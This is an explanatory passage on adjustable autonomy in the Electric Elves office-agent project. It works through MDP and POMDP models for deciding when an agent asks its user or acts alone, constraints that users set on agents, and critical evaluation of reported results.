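Unlimited delays also rule out simple backward induction, because the clock can go back and no state is certain to be the last. Scerri and colleagues used *value iteration*, which starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly recalculates it from the current values of the states that can follow, until the values settle. In the example, if the first guesses are the values without a delay, the value at time 0 rises from 7.72 to 8.03, 8.22, 8.33 and eventually 8.50. The first four figures are also the values of the best plans when zero, one, two and three delays are allowed.

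None of these plans depends on where the user is. Go back to the version without delays, and suppose that the user starts out away from the desk, where the chance of a reply in each period is only 0.1. By the end of each period there is an even chance that the user has reached the desk, and a user who gets there stays. The agent could follow one of these fixed sequences:

- Acting at once is worth 6.
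- Asking once and then acting is worth 5.95.
- Asking twice and then acting is worth 5.84.

An agent that has to commit itself to a sequence should not ask. But an agent with a policy can ask, check the user's location at time 1, and go on waiting only if the user has reached the desk. At time 1 the agent's position is worth 6.7 if the user is at the desk and 6 if not, so this policy is worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.27.

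The gain is small, but it reverses the decision about whether to ask at all.

### What the team expects

The abstract model uses one clock to measure both how late the decision is and how close the team is to its deadline, but a postponement changes only the second. It also takes the quality of the agent's decision as given, even though that quality depends on what the agent currently believes about its user. Scerri and colleagues therefore developed a fuller version for agents that act for a person with a role in a team. Its state includes what the team originally expected of that role, what it expects now and what the agent itself expects. For a meeting, these might be 3:00, 3:15 and 3:30. The state also includes the status of the joint activity and any other aspects of it that the decision affects.

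The original expectation never changes. A coordination change always alters the team's current expectation, and nothing else the agent does affects it. The agent's own expectation changes as evidence comes in, with probabilities that depend on the application.

The reward is a weighted sum, in which the designer sets each weight λ:

R = quality of a reply − λ₁f₁ − λ₂₁f₂₁ − λ₂₂f₂₂ + λ₃f₃ + λ₄f₄.

| Term | Depends on | What it represents |
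|---|---|---|
| Quality of a reply | Which party other than the agent has replied, and when | The value of that party's decision |
| f₁ | Gap between the team's original and current expectations | The price of coordination changes |
| f₂₁ | Time | The wait cost while teammates hear nothing |
| f₂₂ | Gap between the team's current expectation and the agent's | The loss from telling the team something wrong |
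| f₃ | Status of the joint activity | The value of the activity succeeding |
| f₄ | The agent's action | The cost of contacting a particular party |

The contact cost has a plus sign in the formula, so its values must be negative. The value of the joint activity is only implicit in the utility formulas for strategies, but it needs its own term here because the agent would otherwise have no reason to prefer holding a meeting to cancelling it.

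The planning method computes the quality of the agent's decision from f₂₂ and f₃, by averaging over what the user might do, rather than taking it as an input. Suppose the agent has already moved a meeting from 3:00 to 3:15 and now thinks its user is equally likely to arrive at 3:15 or 3:30. The team loses 0.1 for every minute between the original time and the announced time, and 0.3 for every minute between the announced time and the user's arrival. If the agent leaves the meeting at 3:15, the expected loss is 1.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.75. If it moves the meeting to 3:30, the expected loss is 3.0 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.25, so it should leave the meeting at 3:15.

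If the user told the agent which time was right, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25. A reply would therefore be worth 1.5 to the team, before subtracting the losses from waiting and from contacting the user. If the agent becomes 90 percent sure of 3:15, leaving the meeting alone has an expected loss of 1.95, and a perfect reply would reduce it only to 1.65. The reply is then worth 0.3, and the agent may well decide not to ask.

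### The model for meetings

In Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues used this framework to build the *delay MDP*, a template that an agent could fill in for any meeting its user was due to attend. It had about 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divided time very finely. Each state included the meeting's original time, the time relative to the current schedule and whether the meeting was still going ahead.

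The model used the user's location as a sign of lateness instead of storing the agent's estimate of when the user would arrive. Someone who is outside the department just before a meeting is unlikely to be on time. For each short interval, the model included the probability that the user would move from one place to another, such as from the office to the meeting room. The agent could therefore take into account that a user who was hard to reach now might soon be easier to reach, or might turn up.

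The penalty for postponing depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and the time left before the meeting's original start time. The penalty for a fourth postponement was infinite, which ruled it out. In the small example above, a limit of three delays loses very little value, because three delays already achieve 8.33 out of a possible 8.50.

Scerri and colleagues merged f₂₁ and f₂₂ into one term, since both represented the harm of keeping people waiting in the room. The merged term depended on how many minutes late the user was likely to be, and was zero for a user who arrived on time or early. This changes the last calculation. With even odds between 3:15 and 3:30, the expected loss from leaving the meeting at 3:15 is still 3.75. But the expected loss from moving it to 3:30 falls to 3.0, because a user who arrives at 3:15 isn't late, so the agent should now move the meeting.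 Under this definition, an unnecessary postponement incurs only the general penalty for postponing, so the designer has to set that penalty high enough to cover all the harm.

The value of the meeting itself had two parts, one for holding it and one for the user attending. If a meeting is worth 2 without the user and 12 with them, and the user has a 40 percent chance of attending, holding it has an expected value of 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 before any loss from lateness, compared with 0 for cancelling it.

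Contacting a user through a WAP phone, an early type of mobile phone with internet access, carried a higher penalty than opening a dialogue box on a workstation. When the user was away from a desk, this penalty and the slower expected reply were both reasons for the agent to hold back a question.

For one group of meetings, the resulting policy was to ask the user and wait if no answer came. In one of the situations that could follow, the agent would then postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes without permission. This path is written HD in the notation for strategies. If the user had moved or replied, the policy would have led to other actions.

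The auction for a presenter fits the same framework. The team expects a good presenter with enough time to prepare, and this expectation never changes because the agent never reschedules the research meeting. The agent's own expectation is whether it has a strong bid or is likely to receive one in time. The status of the activity is mainly the quality of the best bid and its lead over the second best. If everyone has bid and one bid stands out, the agent can choose a presenter with confidence. If two bids are similar and several people have yet to respond, the agent has more to gain from waiting or from leaving the choice to the team's leader.

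### What the model takes for granted

A policy is optimal only for the probabilities and rewards the designer has put into the model. Scerri and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that users may know better than a designer how quickly and how well they themselves decide. They let users correct the model indirectly, by setting limits on what the agent could do. The agent could also learn the missing figures, but this could take a very large number of interactions.

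When the probabilities are unknown, a common approach is to estimate them from data and then plan as if the estimates were accurate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a monograph on learning to make sequences of decisions, explains this approach. An inaccurate estimate can lead the agent to choose a worse plan, as the small example shows. Suppose the agent believes that its user replies with a probability of 0.4 in each period, but the true probability is 0.1. It will ask twice and then act, which is worth only 5.10, when acting at once would have been worth 6. If the agent instead believes 0.1 when the truth is 0.4, it will act at once for 6 and miss a plan worth 7.72. Underestimating the probability loses more value in this example, and the error is also harder to discover, because an agent that never asks never sees how quickly its user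 would have replied.

The meeting model assumed that a user who replied was always right. If users said they needed fifteen more minutes, the model treated them as certain to arrive on time for the postponed meeting, though users may misjudge such delays. The abstract model doesn't need this assumption, because the expected quality of a person's decision can allow for errors. In the small example, suppose a correct reply is worth 10 and a wrong one −5. The agent should be willing to ask twice if fewer than about 12 percent of replies are wrong, and once if between 12 and 22 percent are wrong. If more than 22 percent are wrong, it should act immediately. If the model treated every reply as correct, the agent would ask twice in all three cases.

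The meeting model also treats the user's location as known, although the agent could only infer it from its sensors. It represents the remaining uncertainty in the probabilities of what the user will do next.

Another simplification is that the process covers one decision and ends when somebody makes it. That suits an announcement about a meeting, but driving a vehicle requires a stream of decisions, and someone must have control at every moment. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) addresses such problems with a policy that chooses which team member acts at each step. The total cost to minimise includes the cost of what happens, the cost of giving control to the chosen member, and a separate cost for switching members, which discourages passing control back and forth for small gains. The members' ways of acting and the transition probabilities may be unknown at first, in which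 case planning becomes a learning problem.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future cost under human control with that under machine control, again using dynamic programming, which includes backward induction. It accounts for the mental effort a person needs to take over and the chance that the attempt fails. That chance of failure adds to the uncertainty in Electric Elves, which was whether a person would respond to a request. Suppose the expected future cost is 10 if the machine keeps control and 6 if the person takes it, and trying to take over has an effort cost of 1. If a failed attempt leaves the machine in control at the same expected cost, trying is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 1/(10 − 6), or 25 percent.

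Several simultaneous decisions are harder to model than one long stream, because the state must describe all of them together. Two meetings with 2,800 states each have up to 7.84 million combined states. Wang and colleagues' model of agents that share one busy person has the same difficulty, even though each task is much simpler. A task with three units of work that the agent can do without an answer has at most 60 states if the agent gives up searching after four failures, but four such tasks together can have almost 13 million. Their method therefore estimates the delays from pairs of tasks instead of solving the whole problem.

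The meeting model also leaves out the plans of other agents, although every attendee has an agent with its own policy. Each agent calculates as if only its own coordination changes could alter the meeting time. It therefore can't anticipate that a colleague's agent will postpone the meeting, but if that happens, it can look up the right action for the new state because its policy covers every state.

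## Limits that users can impose on the plan

Once Electric Elves was in daily use, its users sometimes wanted to overrule the planning model, for example to make sure certain kinds of decisions came to them. A user might know that they always answer if they are in the office when a meeting is due to start.

In principle, the designer could put this knowledge into the model's probabilities and rewards. But Scerri and colleagues thought few users could express it in that form, so they gave users a simple language for *constraints*, or limits on what the agent may do. (These are separate from the coordination constraints that link teammates' tasks.) In an on-screen tool, the user picks features of a situation, such as the meeting time or their own location, and chooses the values for which the limit applies.

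Some users stopped their agents from moving meetings into lunch simply by ruling out states in which the meeting time was 12 pm, which blocked every postponement that would lead to one. Others made their agents ask in certain situations, such as when the user was in the office at meeting time, by ruling out every other action. One constraint made the agent hand over control five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees something about the user's attendance.

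### Four kinds of constraint

Each kind of constraint fixes the probability of some event at zero or one, calculated over everything that could happen while the agent follows its policy. The last two examples are invented.

| Constraint | Meaning | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent never enters such a state | 0 | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action | The agent never takes this action in such a state | 0 | Announcing a decision alone when the user is in the office at meeting time |
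| Required state | The agent sooner or later reaches such a state | 1 | The group knows whether the user is coming |
| Required action | The agent sooner or later takes this action in such a state | 1 | Asking the user |

A plan with a 0.1 percent chance of a noon meeting therefore breaks the lunch rule just as much as a plan that is certain to produce one.

If users forbid a certain action in a state, the agent can still enter that state and do something else. But several constraints together may rule out every action there. The agent then has to stay out of the state, so it can't take any action that might lead to it.

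### Planning within the limits

Ordinary value iteration gives each state a single number, its expected utility. Scerri and colleagues' modified version gives each state three things:

- a flag, which shows whether the agent might break a prohibition from there
- the set of requirements that the agent is certain to meet from there
- the expected utility, calculated as before.

An action gets a flag in a given state if the action is forbidden there, if the state itself is forbidden, or if any possible next state has a flag. An action guarantees the requirements it meets immediately, plus those the agent is certain to meet from every possible next state. Suppose an action can lead to two states. From one, the agent is certain to inform the group and ask the user, but from the other it is certain only to inform the group. The action then guarantees only that the agent will inform the group.

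The agent prefers an action without a flag to one with a flag. Between two that are equal in this respect, it prefers the one that meets more requirements, and it compares utilities only if there is still a tie. An unflagged action worth 5 therefore beats a flagged one worth 500. (The formal rule for requirements applies only when one action meets all those that the other meets and at least one more. It does not settle a choice between informing the group and asking the user.)

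An invented example with three states shows how a prohibition spreads. A meeting is due at 11:45, the user is in the office, and the agent has not yet asked whether they will attend. For simplicity, the numbers already include any loss from waiting.

| State | Action | What may follow | Value without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40, not yet asked | Announce | The decision is final | 5 |
| | Ask | 80%: a reply worth 10; 20%: silence until 11:45 | 9.6 |
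| 11:45, no reply | Announce | The decision is final | 4 |
| | Postpone | The meeting moves to noon | 6 |
| | Ask again | 50%: a reply worth 10; 50%: silence, and the meeting moves to noon | 8 |
| Meeting at noon | – | – | 6 |

Without constraints, the agent should ask at 11:40 and, if necessary, again at 11:45. Suppose the user forbids noon meetings and also forbids the agent to announce a decision on its own at meeting time while the user is in the office.

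At first, only the noon state has a flag. In the first round of calculation, the agent rules out all three actions at 11:45, because the user has forbidden announcing and the other two may lead to noon. It therefore flags the 11:45 state, although the user never mentioned that state. In the second round, the agent also flags asking at 11:40, because asking has a 20 percent chance of leading to the 11:45 state. The only action left at 11:40 is to announce a decision, which is worth 5.

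The user wanted to make the decision, but now has an agent that decides without asking. Neither constraint alone causes this. With only the lunch rule, the agent would ask at 11:40 and announce a decision at 11:45 if it had no reply, for an expected utility of 8.8. With only the office rule, it would follow its original plan, for an expected utility of 9.6. Users therefore can't judge the effect of a constraint without considering the others.

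The agent compares utility last, so it can work out all the flags and requirements first and then run ordinary value iteration on the remaining states and actions. Even if the agent does everything in one pass, the work grows only linearly with the number of constraints.

### What the theorems guarantee

Scerri and colleagues proved two theorems about an agent that follows the resulting policy. First, the agent has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if and only if its starting state has no flag. Second, it is certain to meet every requirement if and only if its starting state's set contains them all.

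The proof of the first theorem sorts states by the smallest number of steps in which the agent could break a prohibition. States where it would do so immediately get a flag, then states one step away from those, then states two steps away, and so on. A state never gets a flag if no sequence of steps from it leads to a violation.

The second theorem needs a convention about cycles. Suppose a user requires the agent to leave a decision to them, and the agent can keep asking indefinitely, with a 40 percent chance of a reply each time. After 20 attempts, the chance that the user has not replied is only 0.004 percent, and it approaches zero with further attempts. But no fixed number of attempts makes a reply certain, so Scerri and colleagues' method treats the requirement as unmet. Cycles don't cause this difficulty for prohibitions, because the method flags a violation if any possible path leads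 to one.

Both guarantees depend on the model's list of possible transitions. The method counts a next state as possible if its probability in the model is above zero, and the size of that probability does not affect the flags. If the chance of silence at 11:40 were 1 percent or 60 percent instead of 20, the flags in the example would be the same. This is useful when the designer has only rough estimates.

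However, the guarantee fails if the model is missing a transition. The meeting model left out the plans of other agents, so a colleague's agent could move the meeting to noon even though the user's own agent never would. The office rule would also fail if the sensors wrongly placed the user outside the building, because the agent would look up its action for the wrong state.

A designer who tries to avoid such gaps by listing every conceivable mishap may end up with a flag on every action. The flags would then not help in choosing an action, because the method treats all violations as equally bad, however likely they are. At 11:45 in the example, postponing is certain to lead to a noon meeting and asking again has only a 50 percent chance of doing so, but both get the same flag.

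Later methods can allow for degrees of risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines safety by the probability of avoiding bad states, and adds information to each state so that a "shield" can restrict the agent's actions accordingly. The safety guarantee holds during and after learning, but the designer must still know the transitions that matter for safety.

### Conflicting constraints

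Suppose the user in the example also requires the agent to ask them at some point. At 11:40, asking would meet this requirement but is prohibited, while announcing a decision is allowed but fails the requirement. Scerri and colleagues ranked prohibitions above requirements, so the agent announces its decision. If a designer reverses the ranking, the agent asks instead.

In both cases, the agent can detect from the state's flag and set of requirements that it cannot satisfy every constraint. It can then warn the user of a possible conflict, and the user can drop one of the constraints.

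The lunch and office rules would not trigger such a warning by themselves, because the agent can obey both by announcing its decision at 11:40, so the user might discover their combined effect only when the agent stopped asking. A tool could show the user how each new constraint changes the plan.

### The effect on planning

To measure how much user constraints simplify planning, Scerri and colleagues combined the constraints of all the Electric Elves users into a set of 10. They added these one at a time, in five different orders, to a meeting model with 2,760 states. They repeated the test on three larger models, which they had made artificially by letting the agent make decisions more often.

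| | No constraints | All 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| States left in the original model | 2,760 | 1,580 |
| Average actions available per remaining state | 3.289 | 2.476 |

The constraints removed 1,180 states, or 43 percent. With fewer actions available as well, the agent had about 3,900 combinations of state and action to consider, down from about 9,100. Planning took 28 percent less time on the original model and 53 percent less on the largest, which had 4,400 states. The agent saved far more time in value iteration than it spent working out the effects of the constraints.

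No user was able or willing to supply 10 constraints, so a single user would see a smaller benefit. Even with all 10, the agent still needed the model to choose among a huge number of possible policies. If every state had the average number of actions, the constraints would reduce the count from about 10^1,427 to 10^622. The test measured only planning effort, so it does not show whether the constraints led to better decisions.

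### Firm limits or a better reward

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) presented the four kinds of constraint as a matter of safety. It argued that people who deal with agents want guarantees that may go beyond what the agent's original model treats as optimal. The paper responded to *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which took up Isaac Asimov's idea that a robot must put protecting people from harm above obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni asked how to define harm precisely, and how an agent could avoid it without an impractical amount of computation.

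User constraints partly avoid the problem of defining harm, because people can list what they don't want. However, these constraints protect only against what somebody has thought to list. They are also orders, so they don't settle what an agent should do when an order would harm someone else.

Ordinary penalties can't provide the same guarantee when the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose that wrongly cancelling a meeting loses 100 units of utility, asking first loses 3, and the agent thinks there is a 2 percent chance that cancelling is wrong. The expected loss from cancelling is 2, so the agent should cancel without asking. A large enough penalty would change this decision, but with any finite penalty the agent will still cancel without asking if it thinks the chance of being wrong is small enough.

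An infinite penalty would rule out an action, and the meeting model used one to prevent a fourth postponement. But if every action has some chance of incurring an infinite penalty, they all have an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent can't compare them. Keeping the prohibition separate from the utility avoids this problem.

The main argument against constraints, which Scerri and colleagues accepted, is that an agent with correct models of how well and how quickly people decide would already choose the best strategy. A constraint would then either change nothing or make the plan worse. In the three-state example, if a noon meeting really is worth 6, the lunch rule alone lowers the expected utility from 9.6 to 8.8.

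Suppose the designer has this figure wrong, and a noon meeting is really worth −40 because the user has to collect a child from school. Without the lunch rule, the agent would follow its original plan, which has a 10 percent chance of ending in a noon meeting and a true expected utility of only 5.0. With the rule, the expected utility is still 8.8. An agent with the correct figure would avoid noon without the rule and also achieve 8.8, so the rule is valuable only because the reward is wrong.

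Constraints are therefore most useful when the designer's figures are often wrong and users have no easier way to correct them. For lunch, a constraint is clearly easier, because the user only has to name a time, while a designer would need to find a penalty that was right relative to every other reward in the model. Current research pursues both approaches. The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lists precisely defined rewards, which help to avoid reward errors, alongside explicit requirements and constraints.

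Users can also misjudge when they will be available. Someone who expects always to answer in the office may be on the phone when the agent asks. If they had barred the agent from deciding while they were in the office, it would have to follow H instead of HA. For the user in the earlier example who takes ten minutes on average to reply, this would lower the expected utility from 8.4 to −9.4, and the other attendees might again wait indefinitely for an answer.

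## What tests of the planned policies showed

Ten people used Electric Elves regularly between June and December 2000, and their agents relied on the MDP for many thousands of decisions about who should have control. Scerri and colleagues reported on this use, compared the MDP's choices with their strategy formulas, applied the formulas to randomly generated teams, and varied the MDP's rewards to see how its policy would change.

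### Seven months in the office

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings the group cancelled for reasons such as travel. The agents usually made at least half of these delays themselves, so they delayed roughly a quarter or more of a typical user's meetings without a person making the decision.

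Agents often acted alone and people often stepped in, which Scerri and colleagues took as a sign that the office needed adjustable autonomy. The figures don't show whether the delays were good decisions, or how often the group's meetings were delayed before it had agents. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

The main evidence of success was that none of the decision trees' four serious errors happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. The MDP did better on wrong cancellations because it attaches a large penalty to them, which favors asking first. The absence of another run of 50 postponements is weaker evidence, because the MDP's ban on a fourth postponement made such a run impossible.

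Seven hundred meetings are also too few to rule out rare errors. If the agents made a serious mistake in one meeting out of 230, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 700. Since nobody reported how often the decision trees went wrong, we can't calculate how much the MDP improved on them.

There was no control group. The same people switched from one design to the other, and some of them had built both. They may have become more forgiving, or better at working around their agents' behavior. The constraints that users added may also have prevented errors the MDP would otherwise have made.

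Scerri and colleagues described other benefits without measuring them. Group members sent very few emails to announce delays, and the agents ordered so many lunches that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers. The agents used a simpler method to order lunch, so this is not evidence for the MDP. But users felt they had less privacy, because their agents posted their locations on a web page. *Incident 44*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, lists this as a violation of the office's privacy and social norms. It also lists the agents' disclosure of the employee ranking they used to settle clashes between meetings. The reward had no term for privacy, so even an optimal policy could have done this kind of harm.

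### Predicted utilities and the MDP's choices

Scerri and colleagues checked whether the MDP chose the strategies with the highest expected utility under their formulas. They looked only at cases where the user stayed in one place, because the formulas assume a constant chance of a reply. The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting.

| Meeting | User's location | A | H | HA | HDA | MDP's choice |
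|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small | Outside the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small | Meeting room | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large | Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large | Outside the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large | Meeting room | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

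Four of the MDP's six choices begin with two postponements. Scerri and colleagues explained that the MDP often postponed first to gain time and reduce its uncertainty, which the formulas do not capture. If one ignores these opening postponements, the MDP chose the strategy with the highest value in every row, or tied for the highest. (They mentioned a slight discrepancy in the first case, but their printed figures don't show one.)

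This allowance is generous because it removes half the steps from a plan such as DDHA. It also hides a real difference in the fifth row, where asking adds nothing according to the formulas, but the MDP's policy is to disrupt a large meeting twice and then ask.

The values also rest on the researchers' own rough estimates of reply times and decision quality. The MDP was meant to implement the same model, so agreement between the MDP and the theory is evidence that the MDP does what the theory recommends, but it does not test whether the theory describes the office correctly.

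The enormous losses under H result from assuming that the wait cost grows exponentially. With the cost function from the earlier examples, the loss would reach 2 × 10¹⁷ after about two and a quarter hours, when everyone would already have left the room. Missing a meeting could not plausibly cause a loss that large when the best strategy in the table is worth 42.

A more realistic limit on the loss changes part of the result. When the wait cost stopped growing after twenty minutes, as in the earlier example, H was still disastrous for a user with a handheld computer. For a user at a workstation, H was better than acting alone but worse than HA. The claim that endless waiting is always disastrous therefore depends on a loss that grows almost without limit.

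### How often a single transfer is enough

To test whether longer strategies are useful outside their office, Scerri and colleagues generated random configurations of 3 to 25 parties. Each party's reply rate and decision quality were chosen at random and held constant. The size and cost of a coordination change were also random, and the wait cost grew exponentially at a rate that varied between configurations. One agent in each configuration could decide instantly, but less well than anyone else.

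The best strategy had more than one transfer of control in 70 percent of cases, though it usually had fewer than eight actions in all. Its length depended on how fast the wait cost grew:

- When the cost grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had one step, which was to hand the decision to the party who would make it best.
- When it grew very fast, most had two steps. The best decision-maker got a brief chance to answer, and then the agent decided.
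- In between, the lengths varied much more, and many strategies included several transfers and coordination changes. There was time to try more than one party, but not enough to wait for any of them indefinitely.

The 70 percent figure depends heavily on the experiment's setup. If the wait cost had grown at a steady rate, with no deadline, one transfer would have been enough in every configuration. The experiment shows that longer strategies can be useful in many kinds of team, but not how many real teams need them.

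In practice, choosing a presenter by auction did not need a flexible policy. The agent chose the presenter in five of seven auctions, and a person chose in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The agents did not wait for all nine members to bid and settled one auction after only four bids. In another, the winner had said he was willing to present but not capable of it.

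An MDP originally controlled these auctions. But the research meetings were similar, so waiting did about the same harm each time, and differences between bidders tended to cancel out. One fixed strategy should be enough under such conditions, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP with three lines of code that followed HA and used the number of bids to estimate how well the agent could decide. They ran this code on the logs of three past auctions.

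| Bids received | Time left when the MDP closed the auction | Time left when the three lines closed it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 8 | 29% | 23% |

In an auction lasting four days, the largest difference would be about six hours. The differences arose because the MDP reacted more to each new bid. Three auctions are a small sample, but the result is useful in practice because the theory correctly identified an unnecessarily complicated part of the system.

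### When the agent asks most often

In another set of experiments, Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in the meeting model's reward, one at a time. For each value, they computed a new policy and counted how many of the 2,800 states it assigned to each action.

As the penalty for postponing increased, the number of states in which the agent asked rose and then fell. The same happened as the penalty for keeping teammates waiting increased. Scerri and colleagues believed that nobody had reported this pattern before.

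An invented example shows how both peaks can arise. Suppose the user is equally likely to be on time or late. If the agent doesn't move the meeting and the user is late, the team loses 10 by waiting in the room, so the expected loss is 5. If the agent asks, the team loses 0.5 from the interruption and 0.5 from waiting for the reply, but the agent then has to postpone only half the time. The table varies the loss from postponing and then multiplies both waiting losses by a common factor.

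| Price of postponing | Waiting losses multiplied by | Loss if the agent leaves the meeting alone | Loss if it postpones | Loss if it asks | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | Postpone |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5.5 | Leave alone |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | Leave alone |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Ask |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3.5 | Postpone |

The agent can postpone without asking when an unnecessary delay would do little harm, and it can be confident that it shouldn't postpone when a delay would do a lot of harm. The right choice depends on what the user knows only when the harm falls between these extremes.

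The cost of waiting produces a peak for a different reason. When this cost is low, the agent's mistakes do little harm, so it can again act alone. When it is high, those mistakes matter a great deal, but waiting for a reply that may not come is too risky for the team, so the agent acts alone even though its decision is poor.

The other actions changed in ways that mostly make sense. As the penalty for postponing rose, the agent postponed in fewer states and more often announced that its user would not attend. As the penalty for waiting rose, it postponed in more states, but only where it had already postponed the meeting twice. A third postponement normally carries a very large penalty, but the agent accepts it when a full room of people is waiting.

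The agent asked in fewer states when the user took longer to reply on average or when the penalty for contacting the user was higher. If the penalty was low enough, the agent sometimes asked even when the expected wait was long, but if replies were slow enough, it never asked.

Most of the fall happened over a narrow range of reply times. Scerri and colleagues explained that the gap in quality between the user's decision and the agent's is often similar from state to state, so the expected wait cost exceeds that gap in many states at about the same reply time. An error in the estimated reply time could therefore change the policy a great deal in or near that range, but matters little elsewhere.

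The reward weights in daily use lay in ranges where small changes made little difference. Scerri and colleagues concluded that small errors in the model should not affect users much, though they warned that the policy could be more sensitive in other applications. Even in this one, the policy was less stable when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user, which affects both the value of an announcement and the expected quality of the agent's decisions. They changed only one weight at a time, so the experiments don't cover several errors at once.

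Counting states is an indirect way to judge a policy. It gives every state equal weight, although states in which the agent has already postponed a meeting twice are presumably much rarer than states in which it has never moved the meeting. A policy could therefore ask in more states and still interrupt its user less often. The counts also don't measure results that matter to users, such as how long people waited or how often an announcement was wrong.

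### A comparison with neglected robots

Scerri and colleagues also tried to reproduce a result from robotics. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) described how a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator neglects it, for example to attend to another robot. A robot steered by joystick can be very effective but fails almost as soon as the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot is potentially less effective but doesn't depend on the operator's attention. Robots that follow waypoints or head for regions of interest fall in between.

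The strategy model can represent all four control modes. Steering by joystick is H, and full autonomy is A. Waypoint control is also H, but its wait cost grows more slowly and the human decision is of lower quality, because the operator gives less detailed guidance. The region-of-interest mode is HDH, where D means the robot starts choosing its own waypoints. When Scerri and colleagues plotted each strategy's expected utility against the speed of the operator's replies, the curves had the same general shape as the robot curves.

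The modellers called the robot curves experimental results, but Goodrich and colleagues had presented them as the characteristics they expected and were still planning their validation experiments. In the first experiment, an operator would drive a robot around a floor of their building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. The match is therefore between two sets of expectations, and it was easy to achieve because the modellers chose the decision qualities and wait costs for each mode.

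In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had 40 people guide simulated robots through mazes, with arithmetic problems and a second robot to distract them. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity. Robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each junction had dropped to zero or close to it.

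Eight people then used a real robot in a condemned building. The robot's performance peaked higher with instructions at each junction than with waypoints but fell faster, the trade-off shown in the 2001 curves. In the simulation, waypoints had been better overall. The results differed largely because the real robot did not always know exactly where it was, so it sometimes misplaced its waypoints.

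Crandall and colleagues also used measurements from one group of people to predict how long a second group would take to find a series of goals with three robots, then timed the second group. Electric Elves had no test of this kind. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in the most complex ones, people with mostly junction-by-junction robots finished much sooner than predicted.

Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, explained that these operators changed their approach when the workload became too high. They spread the robots out and guided whichever one was near a new goal, instead of guiding each robot to a goal in turn. A model with fixed estimates of human behavior can't predict such a change. Office users might similarly stop hurrying to reply if they know that their agent will decide after ten minutes.

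## When the user's state is hidden

The meeting model in Electric Elves treated the user's location as known. An MDP requires the agent to know the current state. When the plan depends on a person, that state can include where the user is, how far along their work is and whether they have read the last message. Usually the agent has only indirect evidence of these things.

*Demonstration of Teamwork in Uncertain Domains using Hybrid BDI-POMDP Systems* (Gupta, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007) describes how an agent loses track of a user's progress on a task when the user is busy and doesn't respond to a request. The agent might then reassign the task repeatedly, even though the work is going well. A POMDP can take this uncertainty into account because it plans over beliefs about the state instead of known states.

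### Updating a belief about a silent user

Suppose an agent has messaged its user, who is either busy at a desk or away. The agent initially estimates a 70 percent chance that the user is busy. In any five-minute period, a busy user has a 50 percent chance of replying, and an absent user has a 5 percent chance.

After five minutes of silence, the agent multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of silence in that state. This gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for busy and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for away. The agent then divides both figures by their total, 0.635, so they add up to one. The probability that the user is away rises from 30 to 45 percent.

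Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 6, and the team loses 1 for every five minutes without a reply. If the chance of a reply in the next five minutes is p, waiting that long and then acting if no reply comes is worth 10p + (1 − p) × (6 − 1) = 5 + 5p. This is better than acting at once if p is above 20 percent, which means the probability that the user is busy must be more than one third.

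| Minutes of silence | Probability that the user is busy | Chance of a reply in the next five minutes | Value of waiting five more minutes, then acting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 37% | 6.8 | Wait |
| 5 | 55% | 30% | 6.5 | Wait |
| 10 | 39% | 23% | 6.1 | Wait |
| 15 | 25% | 16% | 5.8 | Act |

The agent should wait for up to fifteen minutes, which gives an expected utility of 7.2. If it could see whether the user was at the desk, it would wait for a busy user and act at once for an absent one, and the expected utility would be 8.1. The hidden state therefore lowers the expected utility by 0.9.

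An agent does much worse if it treats a guess about the user's state as a fact. If it assumed the user was busy, it would never stop waiting, because a 50 percent chance of a reply always justifies another five minutes. That plan is worth 9 if the user is busy and −9 if the user is away, so its expected value is 3.6, compared with 6 for acting at once.

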